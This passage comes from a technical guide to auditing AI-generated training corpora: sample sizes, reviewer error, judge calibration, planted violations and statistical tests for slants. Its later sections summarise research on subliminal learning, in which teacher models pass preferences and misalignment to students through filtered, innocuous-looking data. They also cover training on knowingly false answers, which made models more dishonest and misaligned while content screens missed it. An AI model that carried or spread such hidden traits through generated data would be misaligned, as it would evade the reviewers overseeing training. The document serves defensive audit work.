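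Even if the developer spent 670 hours reading all 20,000 examples in the top 1% and repaired all 320 violations there, the bound on violations in the rest of the corpus would still be about 2,400. Setting aside the top 1% makes the unread part only 1% smaller, so ruling out a given number of violations in it takes only about 1% less reading.

The table compares four ways of dividing 3,000 reviews. The last column gives the 95% upper bound on the number of violations outside the top 1%, assuming that reviewers find none there.

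| Reviews | Dosing violations found on average | Chance of finding at least one | Violations still possible outside the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 from the whole corpus | 0.6 | 45% | 2,000 |
| 100 from the top 1%, 2,900 from the rest | 1.7 | 82% | 2,050 |
| 500 from the top 1%, 2,500 from the rest | 8.1 | Almost 100% | 2,400 |
| 3,000 from the top 1% | 48 | Almost 100% | No useful bound |

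Moving just 100 reviews to the top group nearly doubles the chance of finding a violation and barely loosens the bound. Moving all of them finds the most violations but leaves the developer with no evidence about 99% of the corpus. For a first audit, the second or third row is better. Once reviewers know what the violations look like, they can search for more without using up the random sample.

A good score helps with the guarantee indirectly. Once the developer has repaired the 320 violations, a random sample of 2,995 from the rest has an 89% chance of containing none, compared with 55% for the original corpus. A sample with no violations gives the tightest bound possible for its size.

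The score caught 80% of the violations, but the developer doesn't know that. If the top 1% contains 320 violations and the rest could contain 2,400, the score may have caught as few as 12%. Its success at the top doesn't show that the low-scoring examples are cleaner. To rule out the 12% case, the developer must either read more randomly chosen low-scoring examples or assume that the violation rate keeps falling as the score falls, which it didn't do in the Pali translations.

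The assumption is weakest when the scoring model resembles the generator. Metzger tested this by having two panels of models grade the same translations without a human reference. The first panel consisted of stronger models. The second consisted of the translators themselves and a similar model, with none grading its own work. Using his own labels for major errors, Metzger found that the first panel rated a randomly chosen translation with a major error as riskier than a randomly chosen one without 92% of the time, compared with 79% for the second panel.

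The stronger panel's figure was 97% when the labels came from the panel's own three models, which had judged the 3,000 translations. The labels therefore tended to miss the same errors as the scores. The comparison isn't exact, because Metzger's 500 translations included many deliberately difficult cases. Still, a developer shouldn't measure a score's accuracy with labels from the model that produced the score.

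A scorer built on the same model as the generator may miss the generator's mistakes. Suppose the generator often asks for the child's age instead of weight, and the scorer gives those answers low scores. All 400 dosing violations could then lie outside the top 1%. Reading 3,000 examples from the top would find none of them, which could wrongly suggest that the corpus has no violations. The plan that draws 2,500 examples at random from the other 99% would still have a 40% chance of including a violation, close to the 45% for a simple random sample.

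For the most important clauses, the developer can combine scores with the clause strata. If the top 1% of scores did include 320 of the violations, the developer would have to read about 73,000 random examples from outside the top 1% to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the other 80. But the dosing clause governs only 4,000 examples, and at most 3,680 of them are outside the top 1%. Reading about 135 of those at random gives the same chance and takes less than five hours.

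## Mistakes by human and model reviewers

A sample of 135 dosing examples has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 80 low-scoring violations, but the reviewer still has to notice it. A reviewer who recognises 70% of the violations they read has only about an 88% chance of flagging at least one. All the sample sizes given so far assume that reviewers notice every violation they read. Reviewers also flag some acceptable examples by mistake.

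### Missed violations

A reviewer's sensitivity, s, is the share of true violations that they recognise when reading them. If the violation rate is p, the reviewer finds a violation in a randomly drawn example with probability s × p, so the equation for a clean sample becomes

(1 − sp)ⁿ = 0.05

The sample now puts a bound on s × p. To get a bound on p, the developer has to divide by s.

| Sensitivity | Clean reviews needed for a bound of 0.1% | Reading time | Upper bound after 2,995 clean reviews |
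|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 | 100 hours | 0.10% |
| 90% | 3,328 | 111 hours | 0.11% |
| 70% | 4,279 | 143 hours | 0.14% |
| 50% | 5,990 | 200 hours | 0.20% |
| 20% | 14,978 | 500 hours | 0.50% |
| 5% | 59,914 | 2,000 hours | 2.0% |

At a sensitivity of zero, no sample is large enough, because the reviewer would pass every example however bad the corpus was.

A model reviewer's sensitivity can be low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model judging the conversations of automated transaction agents caught about a fifth of the kinds of fault present. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate reported by such a judge is uninformative about the true rate. This is correct if nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity, but a developer who knows that it is 20% can still get an upper bound of 0.1% on the true rate from about 15,000 reviews that find no violations.

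An average sensitivity can also mislead. Reviewers who catch every violation of 35 clauses and none of the other 15 might average 70%, but however much they read, their reviews would give no information about how often those 15 are violated. The developer should therefore measure sensitivity separately for the clauses that matter most.

### False alarms

The false positive rate, f, is the share of acceptable examples that a reviewer wrongly marks as violations. The share of all examples that the reviewer flags is then

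a = sp + f(1 − p)

When violations are rare, almost every example is acceptable, so even a tiny false positive rate produces many false alarms. Dobi and colleagues give an example with a true rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%. The measured rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true one, and about half of the flagged items are acceptable. Missing 10% of violations lowers the measured rate by at most 10%, but the relative error from false alarms grows without limit as violations get rarer. In the invented corpus, where the true rate is 0.02%, a reviewer with the same error rates would flag 360 of the 400 violations along with 2,000 acceptable examples.

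False positives would also cause an acceptance plan to reject good corpora. A reviewer with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about five examples on average in a sample of 5,320 from a corpus with no violations. A plan that allows up to two flagged examples would reject that corpus 90% of the time.

The remedy is to have a second reviewer, or a small panel, reread every flagged example and to count only confirmed violations. In this case that means rereading only about five examples, so a panel could spend an hour on each.

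A second review of flagged examples can't catch violations that the first reviewer missed, because nobody rereads the examples that the first reviewer passed. It can also add a few misses by rejecting real violations. If the first reviewer recognises 70% of violations and the panel confirms 95% of those, the whole procedure has a sensitivity of 66.5%, and bounding the violation rate at 0.1% takes 4,504 reviews with no confirmed violations.

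Reducing misses requires a second reader for the examples that passed. Two readers who each recognise 70% of violations, and whose misses are independent, would together recognise 91%. The sample could then shrink from 4,279 examples to 3,291, but reading each example twice would take 6,582 readings instead of 4,279. If the developer knows the readers' sensitivity, reading more examples once is a more efficient way to bound the violation rate than reading fewer twice. The best reason to read examples twice is to measure that sensitivity.

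### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A developer who knows s and f can work back from the share of flagged examples to the true rate by solving the equation above for p:

p = (a − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, with both error rates estimated from a human-labelled calibration set.

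In the earlier example about length, the model marked 6.5% of all examples as violations. In the sample that people also read, it correctly marked 55 of the 60 violations and wrongly marked 15 of the 940 acceptable examples. Its sensitivity is 91.7% and its false positive rate is 1.6%. The corrected violation rate is (6.5% − 1.6%) / (91.7% − 1.6%), or 5.4%, close to the 5.5% from prediction-powered inference.

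The correction works much less well for rare violations. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% reads the whole invented corpus and flags 2,360 examples, or 0.118%. With the exact error rates, the formula correctly gives 0.02%. But the developer has to estimate the false positive rate. If the judge wrongly flags one of 1,000 examples that people have found acceptable, the 95% interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. The formula gives about 2,570 violations at the bottom of that interval and a negative number at any rate above 0.118%.

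Dobi and colleagues show where the trouble comes from with an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected estimate:

Var(p̂) ≈ [Var(a) + p²Var(s) + (1 − p)²Var(f)] / (s − f)²

When p is small, multiplying by p² nearly eliminates the uncertainty about sensitivity, but (1 − p)² is close to 1, so almost all the uncertainty about false positives remains. To know the judge's false positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check its verdicts on about 384,000 acceptable examples. Reading all 2,360 flagged examples is far easier. It takes 79 hours and finds the 360 true violations among them. Dividing 360 by the judge's sensitivity of 90% then gives an estimated 400 violations in total.

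The Rogan–Gladen formula also magnifies sampling error when its denominator is small. If a judge flags 30% of violations and 20% of acceptable examples, the formula divides by the difference, 0.1, which makes every sampling error ten times as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable with weak judges like this, and considers prediction-powered inference with an adjustable weight on the judge's verdicts as an alternative. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula assumes a judge that does better than guessing.

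Users of the formula also assume that the judge has the same error rates in the calibration set and in the data they want to correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to 65,704 pairs of items from scientific peer reviews, which a model had classified as similar or not. The calibration set contained no pairs in which both items came from human reviewers, and the paper calls the transfer to such pairs "plausible but untested". The false positive rate was estimated from three errors in 94 calibration pairs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. A developer who calibrates a judge on last year's corpus similarly assumes that its error rates are the same on the output of this year's generator. Developers can avoid this assumption by drawing the calibration examples at random from the corpus they are auditing.

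### Do people miss more when violations are rare?

Reviewers' sensitivity may fall when violations are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a simulated baggage check, the same drop in prevalence made misses four times as common, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

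The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of patients with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session that they knew was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how common cancer was, but one would expect radiologists to take more care with apparently real patients than in a study.

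People seem to miss rare targets because they become more cautious about reporting them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that some weak results went unpublished. Inattention probably contributes too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

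Taking a majority vote among several reviewers may not catch more violations. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each reviewer independently recognises a violation with probability s, a majority of three does so with probability s³ + 3s²(1 − s), which is lower than s whenever s is below 50%. For rare violations, it is therefore safer to send an example to second review if any reviewer flags it.

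*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other remedies for missed rare targets that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Detection increased only when people did short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned after each answer whether they were right. These bursts also increased false alarms.

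Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform. Participants received feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers, and a fifth of the remaining images showed cancerous cells. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each answer normally makes the low-prevalence effect stronger, probably because people learn from it how rare the targets are, whereas with a balanced set they learn that targets are common. For a corpus audit, fewer misses are worth the extra false alarms, since a second review can remove false alarms but can't recover misses.

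The evidence on written material is thinner and mixed. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, had people sort emails and concluded that a low share of phishing messages can affect their classifications. But Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, found a shift in the other direction when they asked 138 students whether each of 240 short statements described a mental illness. For about half of the students, the share of clear cases fell from a third to 4% during the task, and these students began to count more statements as illness. The effect was small. An earlier study they cite found the same pattern when people judged whether research proposals were unethical.

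Feedback may explain the difference, because people who get no feedback sometimes widen a category as clear examples of it become rarer. Reviewers of training data seldom learn whether their verdicts were right, so they might become too strict about vague clauses while still missing rare violations of precise ones. None of these experiments had people check long answers against a written specification, and few of the search studies tested targets rarer than 1%. The size and direction of the effect in corpus review are unknown.

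### Measuring sensitivity with planted violations

The mammogram study also suggests that the developer can measure sensitivity directly by mixing known violations into the review queue without telling the reviewers which they are. No radiologist in the study reported recognising a planted case. The developer must keep the planted examples out of the training file and the violation count.

Suppose the developer plants 50 violations and the reviewers catch 35. The estimated sensitivity is 70%, but the true figure could be as low as 55%. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the developer can allow a 2.5% risk of overstating the sensitivity and a 2.5% risk that the sample happens to contain too few violations. Showing that the violation rate is below 0.1% then takes about 6,660 clean reviews, compared with 4,279 if the sensitivity were known to be 70%. If the developer plants 200 violations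 and the reviewers catch 140, it takes about 5,840. The extra 150 planted examples take five hours to read but reduce the rest of the reading by about 27 hours.

Planting fifty violations among several thousand examples makes violations far more common than the 0.02% in the invented corpus, which may keep reviewers more alert. Any added alertness doesn't bias the audit as long as the developer spreads the planted examples through the whole queue, but the measured sensitivity won't apply to a later audit without them. Planting is also better for measuring sensitivity than for raising it, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

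Planted violations can easily be too obvious. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing systems. The systems found nearly all the errors in the first version, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting important information. The best system then caught 71 and the worst 30. For the dosing clause, deleting the question about weight from an otherwise good answer would make a fairer test than writing a reckless answer from scratch.

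*Counting the Bandages* (2026) also measures reviewer effort. It plants one wrong figure in a short financial brief, such as a number with transposed digits or one from another company, and counts how many source figures a model reviewer looks up. For human reviewers, a developer could record the time spent on each example, since a steady fall in reading time may be an early sign of falling sensitivity.

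The main weakness of planting violations is that developers can plant only the kinds they have already imagined. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. Reusing real violations from earlier audits makes the test more realistic, but it still includes only violations that somebody recognised. Reviewers could catch every planted example and still miss an unforeseen kind of violation throughout the corpus.

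### Estimating misses from two reviewers

Capture–recapture needs no planted examples. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake: they mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. In an audit, two reviewers take the place of the two catches. They read the same examples without seeing each other's verdicts, and a panel removes the false alarms. If one reviewer finds n₁ violations, the other finds n₂, and m are in both sets, the estimated total is

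N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose two human reviewers read the same 600 randomly chosen dosing examples. The first finds 40 violations, the second finds 45, and they have 30 in common. The estimated total is 60. Together they found 55 of these, so about five remain unseen. The first reviewer caught 30 of the second's 45, a sensitivity of 67%, and the second caught 30 of the first's 40, or 75%.

The method requires both reviewers to find a fair number of the same violations. Two people who read 3,000 random examples from the whole corpus would probably find one or none, so the method works only where violations are concentrated, such as within a faulty clause or among the examples with the highest risk scores.

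It also assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. If the 600 examples contained another 20 violations that neither person could recognise, the three counts would be the same and the estimate would still be 60. *Errors in visual search* (2024) found that people's misses were almost entirely random when the targets were clearly visible, but that more of the misses were consistent with harder targets. This suggests that capture–recapture tends to understate the number of subtle violations.

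### Errors that model judges share

Copies of one model are especially likely to miss the same errors. When Litvak ran the general-purpose models on the same papers three times, the repeat runs found no additional errors. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, had a model judge mathematical proofs and found that the benefit of extra votes from the same model soon levelled off.

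Different models catch more errors together than any one does alone. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models caught 91 of the 100 errors between them, and adding two commercial reviewing tools raised the total to 93. But Litvak didn't measure false positives, and the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors. If ten judges each had a false positive rate of 0.1% and wrongly flagged different examples, the developer would have to recheck about 20,000 acceptable examples from the invented corpus.

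All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in judges that compare a clinical note with a transcript of the consultation. Given pairs of notes that differed by one error, eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. Voting and rewording the instructions didn't produce usable detection.

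This is a problem for the dosing clause, because a response that never asks for the child's weight is an omission. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Their two versions of this method still detected only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% and 6.2% of complete notes. An audit has the advantage that the specification already states what should be there, so the developer can ask "Does the response ask for the child's weight before suggesting a dose?" instead of "Does this response break any rule?"

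Nie and colleagues also found that checking a specific suspected error is easier than finding one. When the same model judged proposed errors instead of whole proofs, its score on a standard measure of accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. A model could therefore flag many possible violations and leave a stricter check to another model or a person. Violations that the first model doesn't flag would still be missed.

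Human reviewers may not share the models' difficulty in noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. Capture–recapture therefore works better with a human and a model as reviewers than with two models. The developer should also remeasure a judge's sensitivity whenever its model changes. In one policy area at Pinterest, the share of violations that individual models recognised ranged from 14 percentage points below a single trained reviewer's to four points above it.

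### Clauses with no agreed answer

Sensitivity and false positive rates are defined only when there is a correct verdict. There may not be a correct verdict for a clause that requires a warm tone, and a larger sample doesn't help. Dobi and colleagues find that when the interpretation of a policy is the limiting factor, more labels don't make the result more convincing.

The developer should first measure how much reviewers disagree. Percentage agreement is useless for rare violations, because two reviewers who never flag anything agree every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade how serious various omissions were, kappa was 0.18 without written criteria. Another pair of models, grading a larger set with written criteria, reached 0.66. The change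 of models and items may account for some of the improvement, but clearer criteria are easy to try.

If reviewers still disagree, reporting a single violation rate would hide the disagreement. Suppose three people check 1,000 examples against the warmth clause. All three flag 12, at least two flag 30, and at least one flags 80. The rate is 1.2%, 3% or 8%, depending on how many votes count as a violation. The disagreement doesn't affect the decision if the tolerable rate is 10%, but if it is 5%, the developer has to choose a voting rule, and should do so before anyone sees the counts.

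Developers can also use the disputed examples to improve the clause. At Pinterest, most false alarms are borderline material, and experts use them to tighten the instructions for the model that labels content. A developer could settle the most common dispute by adding a sentence to the warmth clause. Reviewers would then have to judge the whole sample again, including the examples they had agreed on, because the new wording may change those verdicts too.

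## Why slants escape random review, and how to test for them

Reviewers who agree on every verdict and never miss a violation can still pass a slanted corpus, because they judge one example at a time and a slant is a tendency across many. The slant may appear only in a narrow context that few sampled examples touch. Every example may be acceptable while the proportions are wrong. The text may also transmit a trait of the model that wrote it without containing anything a reader could recognise. Reading more random examples helps with narrow contexts, though slowly. It helps with wrong proportions only if reviewers record more than pass or fail, and it doesn't help with traits that readers can't recognise.

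### Slants in a narrow context

Suppose that 1,000 examples in the invented corpus show a user asking whether to complain to a regulator about a technology company, and nearly all the responses suggest settling the matter with the company instead. When users ask the same thing about banks or airlines, the responses explain how to complain. Each response is reasonable on its own, so a reviewer who sees one or two of the technology examples has no reason to suspect a pattern. A random sample of 3,000 contains 1.5 of them on average and has a 22% chance of containing none. To see about 20, reviewers would have to read 40,000 examples, which would take more than 1,300 hours.

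Sampling each clause separately may not help either. If these examples fall under a general clause on consumer advice that governs 100,000 examples, they make up 1% of that stratum, and a sample of 66 would contain fewer than one of them on average.

A search for the word "regulator" would collect most of them in seconds, but someone has to think of searching for it. The developer can list the subjects on which a biased answer would matter most, such as its own products, its competitors and elections, and sample each one separately, but this catches only slants on the listed subjects.

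### Wrong proportions among acceptable examples

In the earlier example, political answers are fair to both parties but tend to give one of them the last word. Suppose the clause on balance governs 40,000 such answers. If the same party has the last word in 55% of them, the corpus is slanted but contains no violations of the clause. Reviewers who read 783 of these answers would find no violations, and the developer would report an upper bound of 0.4% on the violation rate. That bound would be correct even if the same party had the last word in every answer.

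To detect the slant, reviewers have to record which party had the last word. The developer can then test whether the share differs from 50% by more than chance would explain. If the true share is p, the number of relevant examples needed is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of reporting a slant in either direction when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of detecting a slant of the stated size.

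| True split | Relevant examples needed | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 194 | 6 hours |
| 55/45 | 780 | 26 hours |
| 52/48 | 4,900 | 160 hours |
| 51/49 | 19,600 | 650 hours |

Halving the imbalance to be detected roughly quadruples the number of examples reviewers must read. The formula assumes a very large population, so for a clause with 40,000 examples the last figure falls to about 13,200. Reviewers should draw these examples from the clause's own stratum, since finding 780 of them in a sample of the whole corpus would mean reading 39,000.

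The test can miss a small slant. If each party gets the last word in exactly half of 780 sampled answers, either party's true share could still be anywhere from 46.5% to 53.5%. The developer therefore has to decide in advance how large an imbalance matters, just as it sets a tolerable violation rate. The experiments on small doses of bad data are little help in making that decision, because they counted bad examples, and the answers that make up a slant are each acceptable.

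Recording mistakes also make a slant harder to detect. If reviewers write down the wrong party 10% of the time, a 55/45 split looks like 54/46, and detecting it takes about 1,220 examples. If half of the answers favour neither party, reviewers have to read twice as many to collect the same number that favour one.

A model could label all 40,000 answers and remove the sampling error, but it may mistake one party for the other more often than the reverse. Suppose it mistakes party A for party B in 1% of cases and B for A in 3%. A balanced corpus would then appear to be split 51/49 in favor of A. The developer can check for this by swapping the parties' names in a few hundred answers and seeing whether the labels switch too.

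The last word is only one possible sign of favour. A corpus could give each party the last word equally often but give one of them longer summaries or warmer adjectives, and a test of proportions can't detect a slant in a feature nobody recorded. The test also needs a target proportion. A clause about balance implies 50/50, but few specifications state how often a response should recommend seeing a doctor. When the specification gives no target, the developer needs another corpus for comparison.

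### Traits that no reader can see

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) summarise the experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that referred to the trait and trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers also passed on misalignment through numbers. The model that answered Michael in German, described earlier, acquired its habit in a similar way.

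Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on text the teacher generated, on any topic, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

Lists of numbers are very different from an alignment corpus, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and they kept only those above 0.95 out of 1 for training. The same model that wrote the paraphrases also produced a control set without the instruction. Compared with the control, training on 10,000 paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1. The effect was only two or three points for elephants and wolves, and it wasn't statistically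 significant for owls.

The effect on dolphins was almost as large, 18.1 points, when the sentences insulted them. A reviewer reading those paraphrases clause by clause would have inferred the opposite slant. The researchers read the paraphrases that a second model had flagged and found only seven about dolphins that softened or reversed the insult. But Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked how faithful the paraphrases were overall, and that subtle differences in meaning may have survived.

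In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred more than preferences. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests, none of which mentioned letters or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in a variant of the training method. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text alone. Such a trait would be especially hard to catch because the data gives no sign of it and the trained model shows it only in a narrow context.

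A model can also pass on a bias by judging text that another model wrote. SpecAlign's preference pairs, for example, depend on a judge's verdict about which answers break a rule. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write lists of numbers and a biased judge choose between them. Training a student model on the judge's choices increased its preference for the judge's favourite animal, and training on the reversed choices reduced it. The effect was uneven and weakest for pandas. The researchers derived the choices from the difference between the judge's probabilities with and without the bias, which isolates the bias more cleanly than an ordinary verdict on quality would.

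*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) removed that advantage. Its students wrote invented words or numbers, a judge that preferred one animal scored this output, and training made high-scoring outputs more likely. Two of the 48 settings were invalid, and in 17 the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal. The effects were small. The paper gives the example of a 7% difference in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and in several settings the animal the student actually named hardly changed. However, when Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these dispositions did appear in the students' answers.

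### How much the effect depends on training and origin

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. With 10,000 number lists, the effect appeared at some add-on sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% when tested with none. The original model named wolves in 8.9%.

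*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) agrees that the training method matters but disputes that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student named cats 87% of the time with the smallest possible LoRA add-on and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference when the student was trained on far more new lists, but repeating a small set didn't have the same effect. Penalties intended to keep a model close to its starting point strengthened the transfer.

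This matters for a corpus of 2,000,000 examples, which is large enough that training all the weights may not protect the model. The comparison is loose, though, because every list in these experiments came from a teacher with the same strong preference, and a real generator's biases may be weaker or vary with the subject.

Shared origin seems to matter more than the training method. In the original study, a preference passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small models whose history is public. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in initial weights and training data order, 19%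 of students exceeded every control, by a median of 0.8 points. Transfer can therefore happen without a shared origin, but the effect is usually tiny. They also observed transfer with full fine-tuning, further evidence against the claim that LoRA causes it.

Some transfer between unrelated models may have a simpler explanation, which is that readers can detect the trait in the training text. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, a teacher model with a preference answered everyday requests, and the preference crossed between model families. People and models who later read the filtered answers could often identify the preference.

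Developers often generate data with a model related to the one they intend to train, as Anthropic did when it used Claude to write training examples for Claude. Using an unrelated generator would reduce the risk. Otherwise, developers can record which model wrote each example and test that model directly for unwanted traits. Gisler and colleagues suggest that testing the model may still work when inspecting the data fails, but the tests can reveal only the traits they cover.

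Counting may detect a trait that no reader can see. Tang and colleagues measured how often a biased teacher used each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. No individual list contained any pattern, but the lists kept 40% to 92% of the original effect in one family of models and only 5% to 36% in another. At least part of the signal was therefore in how often each number appeared, which a comparison of whole corpora could in principle detect.

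### Readable text with an unexpected effect

Reviewers can also understand every word of a corpus and misjudge what it will do to a model. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on sets of answers that contained no harmful advice but rested on one false claim, such as that Britain voted in 2016 to stay in the European Union. They made two versions of each set. For the "instructed" version, they told the generating model to answer incorrectly and never admit it. For the "immersive" version, they described a world in which the false claim was true. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers.

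Both versions made models state the false fact, but the instructed version caused more misalignment on unrelated questions for 11 of the 12 facts. The more strongly a model still represented the true fact internally after training, the more misaligned it became. The researchers suggest that a model learns something like dishonesty when it has to assert what it doesn't believe.

Two content screens, Llama Guard and a GPT-4o judge, checked 400 answers from each version for seven of the facts. Neither screen identified any of the sets as harmful. Most sets had no flagged answers, and the highest share was 2.25% for Llama Guard and 1.25% for GPT-4o, both in the instructed set about Britain. The screens do recognise overt harm, since Llama Guard flagged 76% of a set of bad medical advice and GPT-4o flagged 96%.

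A reviewer with a clause about accuracy would have caught these answers, because they all rest on a false claim. Neither the reviewer nor the screens could have told which version would do more damage. A harder case is a true statement that contradicts what the model learned earlier, such as one about a law that has since changed. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues expect that such statements could have the same effect, but they haven't tested facts from after the model's training.

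### Comparing whole corpora

Individual examples may not reveal a slant, so the developer can compare sets of examples. The most controlled comparison sends the same prompts to two generators. Suppose the corpus's generator and an unrelated model answer the same 1,000 political prompts, and party A gets the last word in 520 of the generator's answers and 480 of the other model's. If the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). But suppose both models gave the same party the last word on 800 of the prompts. On the other 200, party A got the last word only from the generator 120 times and only from the other model 80 times. A split of 120 to 80 is much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.005).

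In a variation, the developer keeps the same generator and changes one detail of the prompt. To test for the slant about regulators, the developer could take 500 prompts about technology companies, replace each company with a bank, and compare how often the two sets of responses explain how to complain.

Both designs require someone to choose what to record, and changing a detail also requires guessing which detail matters. Comparing two generators misses any slant they share, and models trained on much of the same text may well share some. The comparison also shows only that the generators differ, not which one is slanted. Because it holds the prompts fixed, it won't reveal a slant in the choice of questions if the generator wrote those too.

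If nobody knows what to record, the developer can train a classifier to tell the two corpora apart. The classifier learns from part of each corpus, then predicts which corpus each unseen example came from. With 1,000 unseen examples from each corpus, accuracy above about 52% is unlikely to be luck, which suggests that the corpora differ somehow.

The difference may be trivial, however. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained a classifier that only counts words to separate their instructed and immersive answers, and it was right 89.3% of the time. With only function words such as "the" and "of", it still scored 71.8%. But when they trained it on six facts and tested it on the seventh, accuracy fell to 59.6%, where guessing would give 50%. It had mostly learned wording tied to particular facts, which did not predict misalignment in new data. A developer should therefore keep all examples from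 one seed or template together, in either the training set or the test set.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how important a difference is. If party A has the last word in 55% of one corpus and 50% of another, a classifier that relies on this difference alone can be right at most 52.5% of the time. Two corpora with different punctuation could be far easier to separate. The test also needs a trusted reference corpus on the same subjects, and it misses whatever the classifier can't represent. For instance, a classifier that only counts words ignores their order, so it can't detect who had the last word.

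The developer can give a language model batches of examples, perhaps some from each corpus, and ask it to describe in plain words what distinguishes them. It might suggest that answers about technology companies seldom mention regulators. These suggestions need checking on examples the model hasn't read, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance. If the model considers 200 possible slants and none is real, about ten will pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. The developer could test the ten most plausible slants on fresh data, each with a 0.5% false-positive rate, which keeps the total risk of a false positive at about 5%. Detecting a 55/45 split then takes about 1,330 relevant examples instead of 780.

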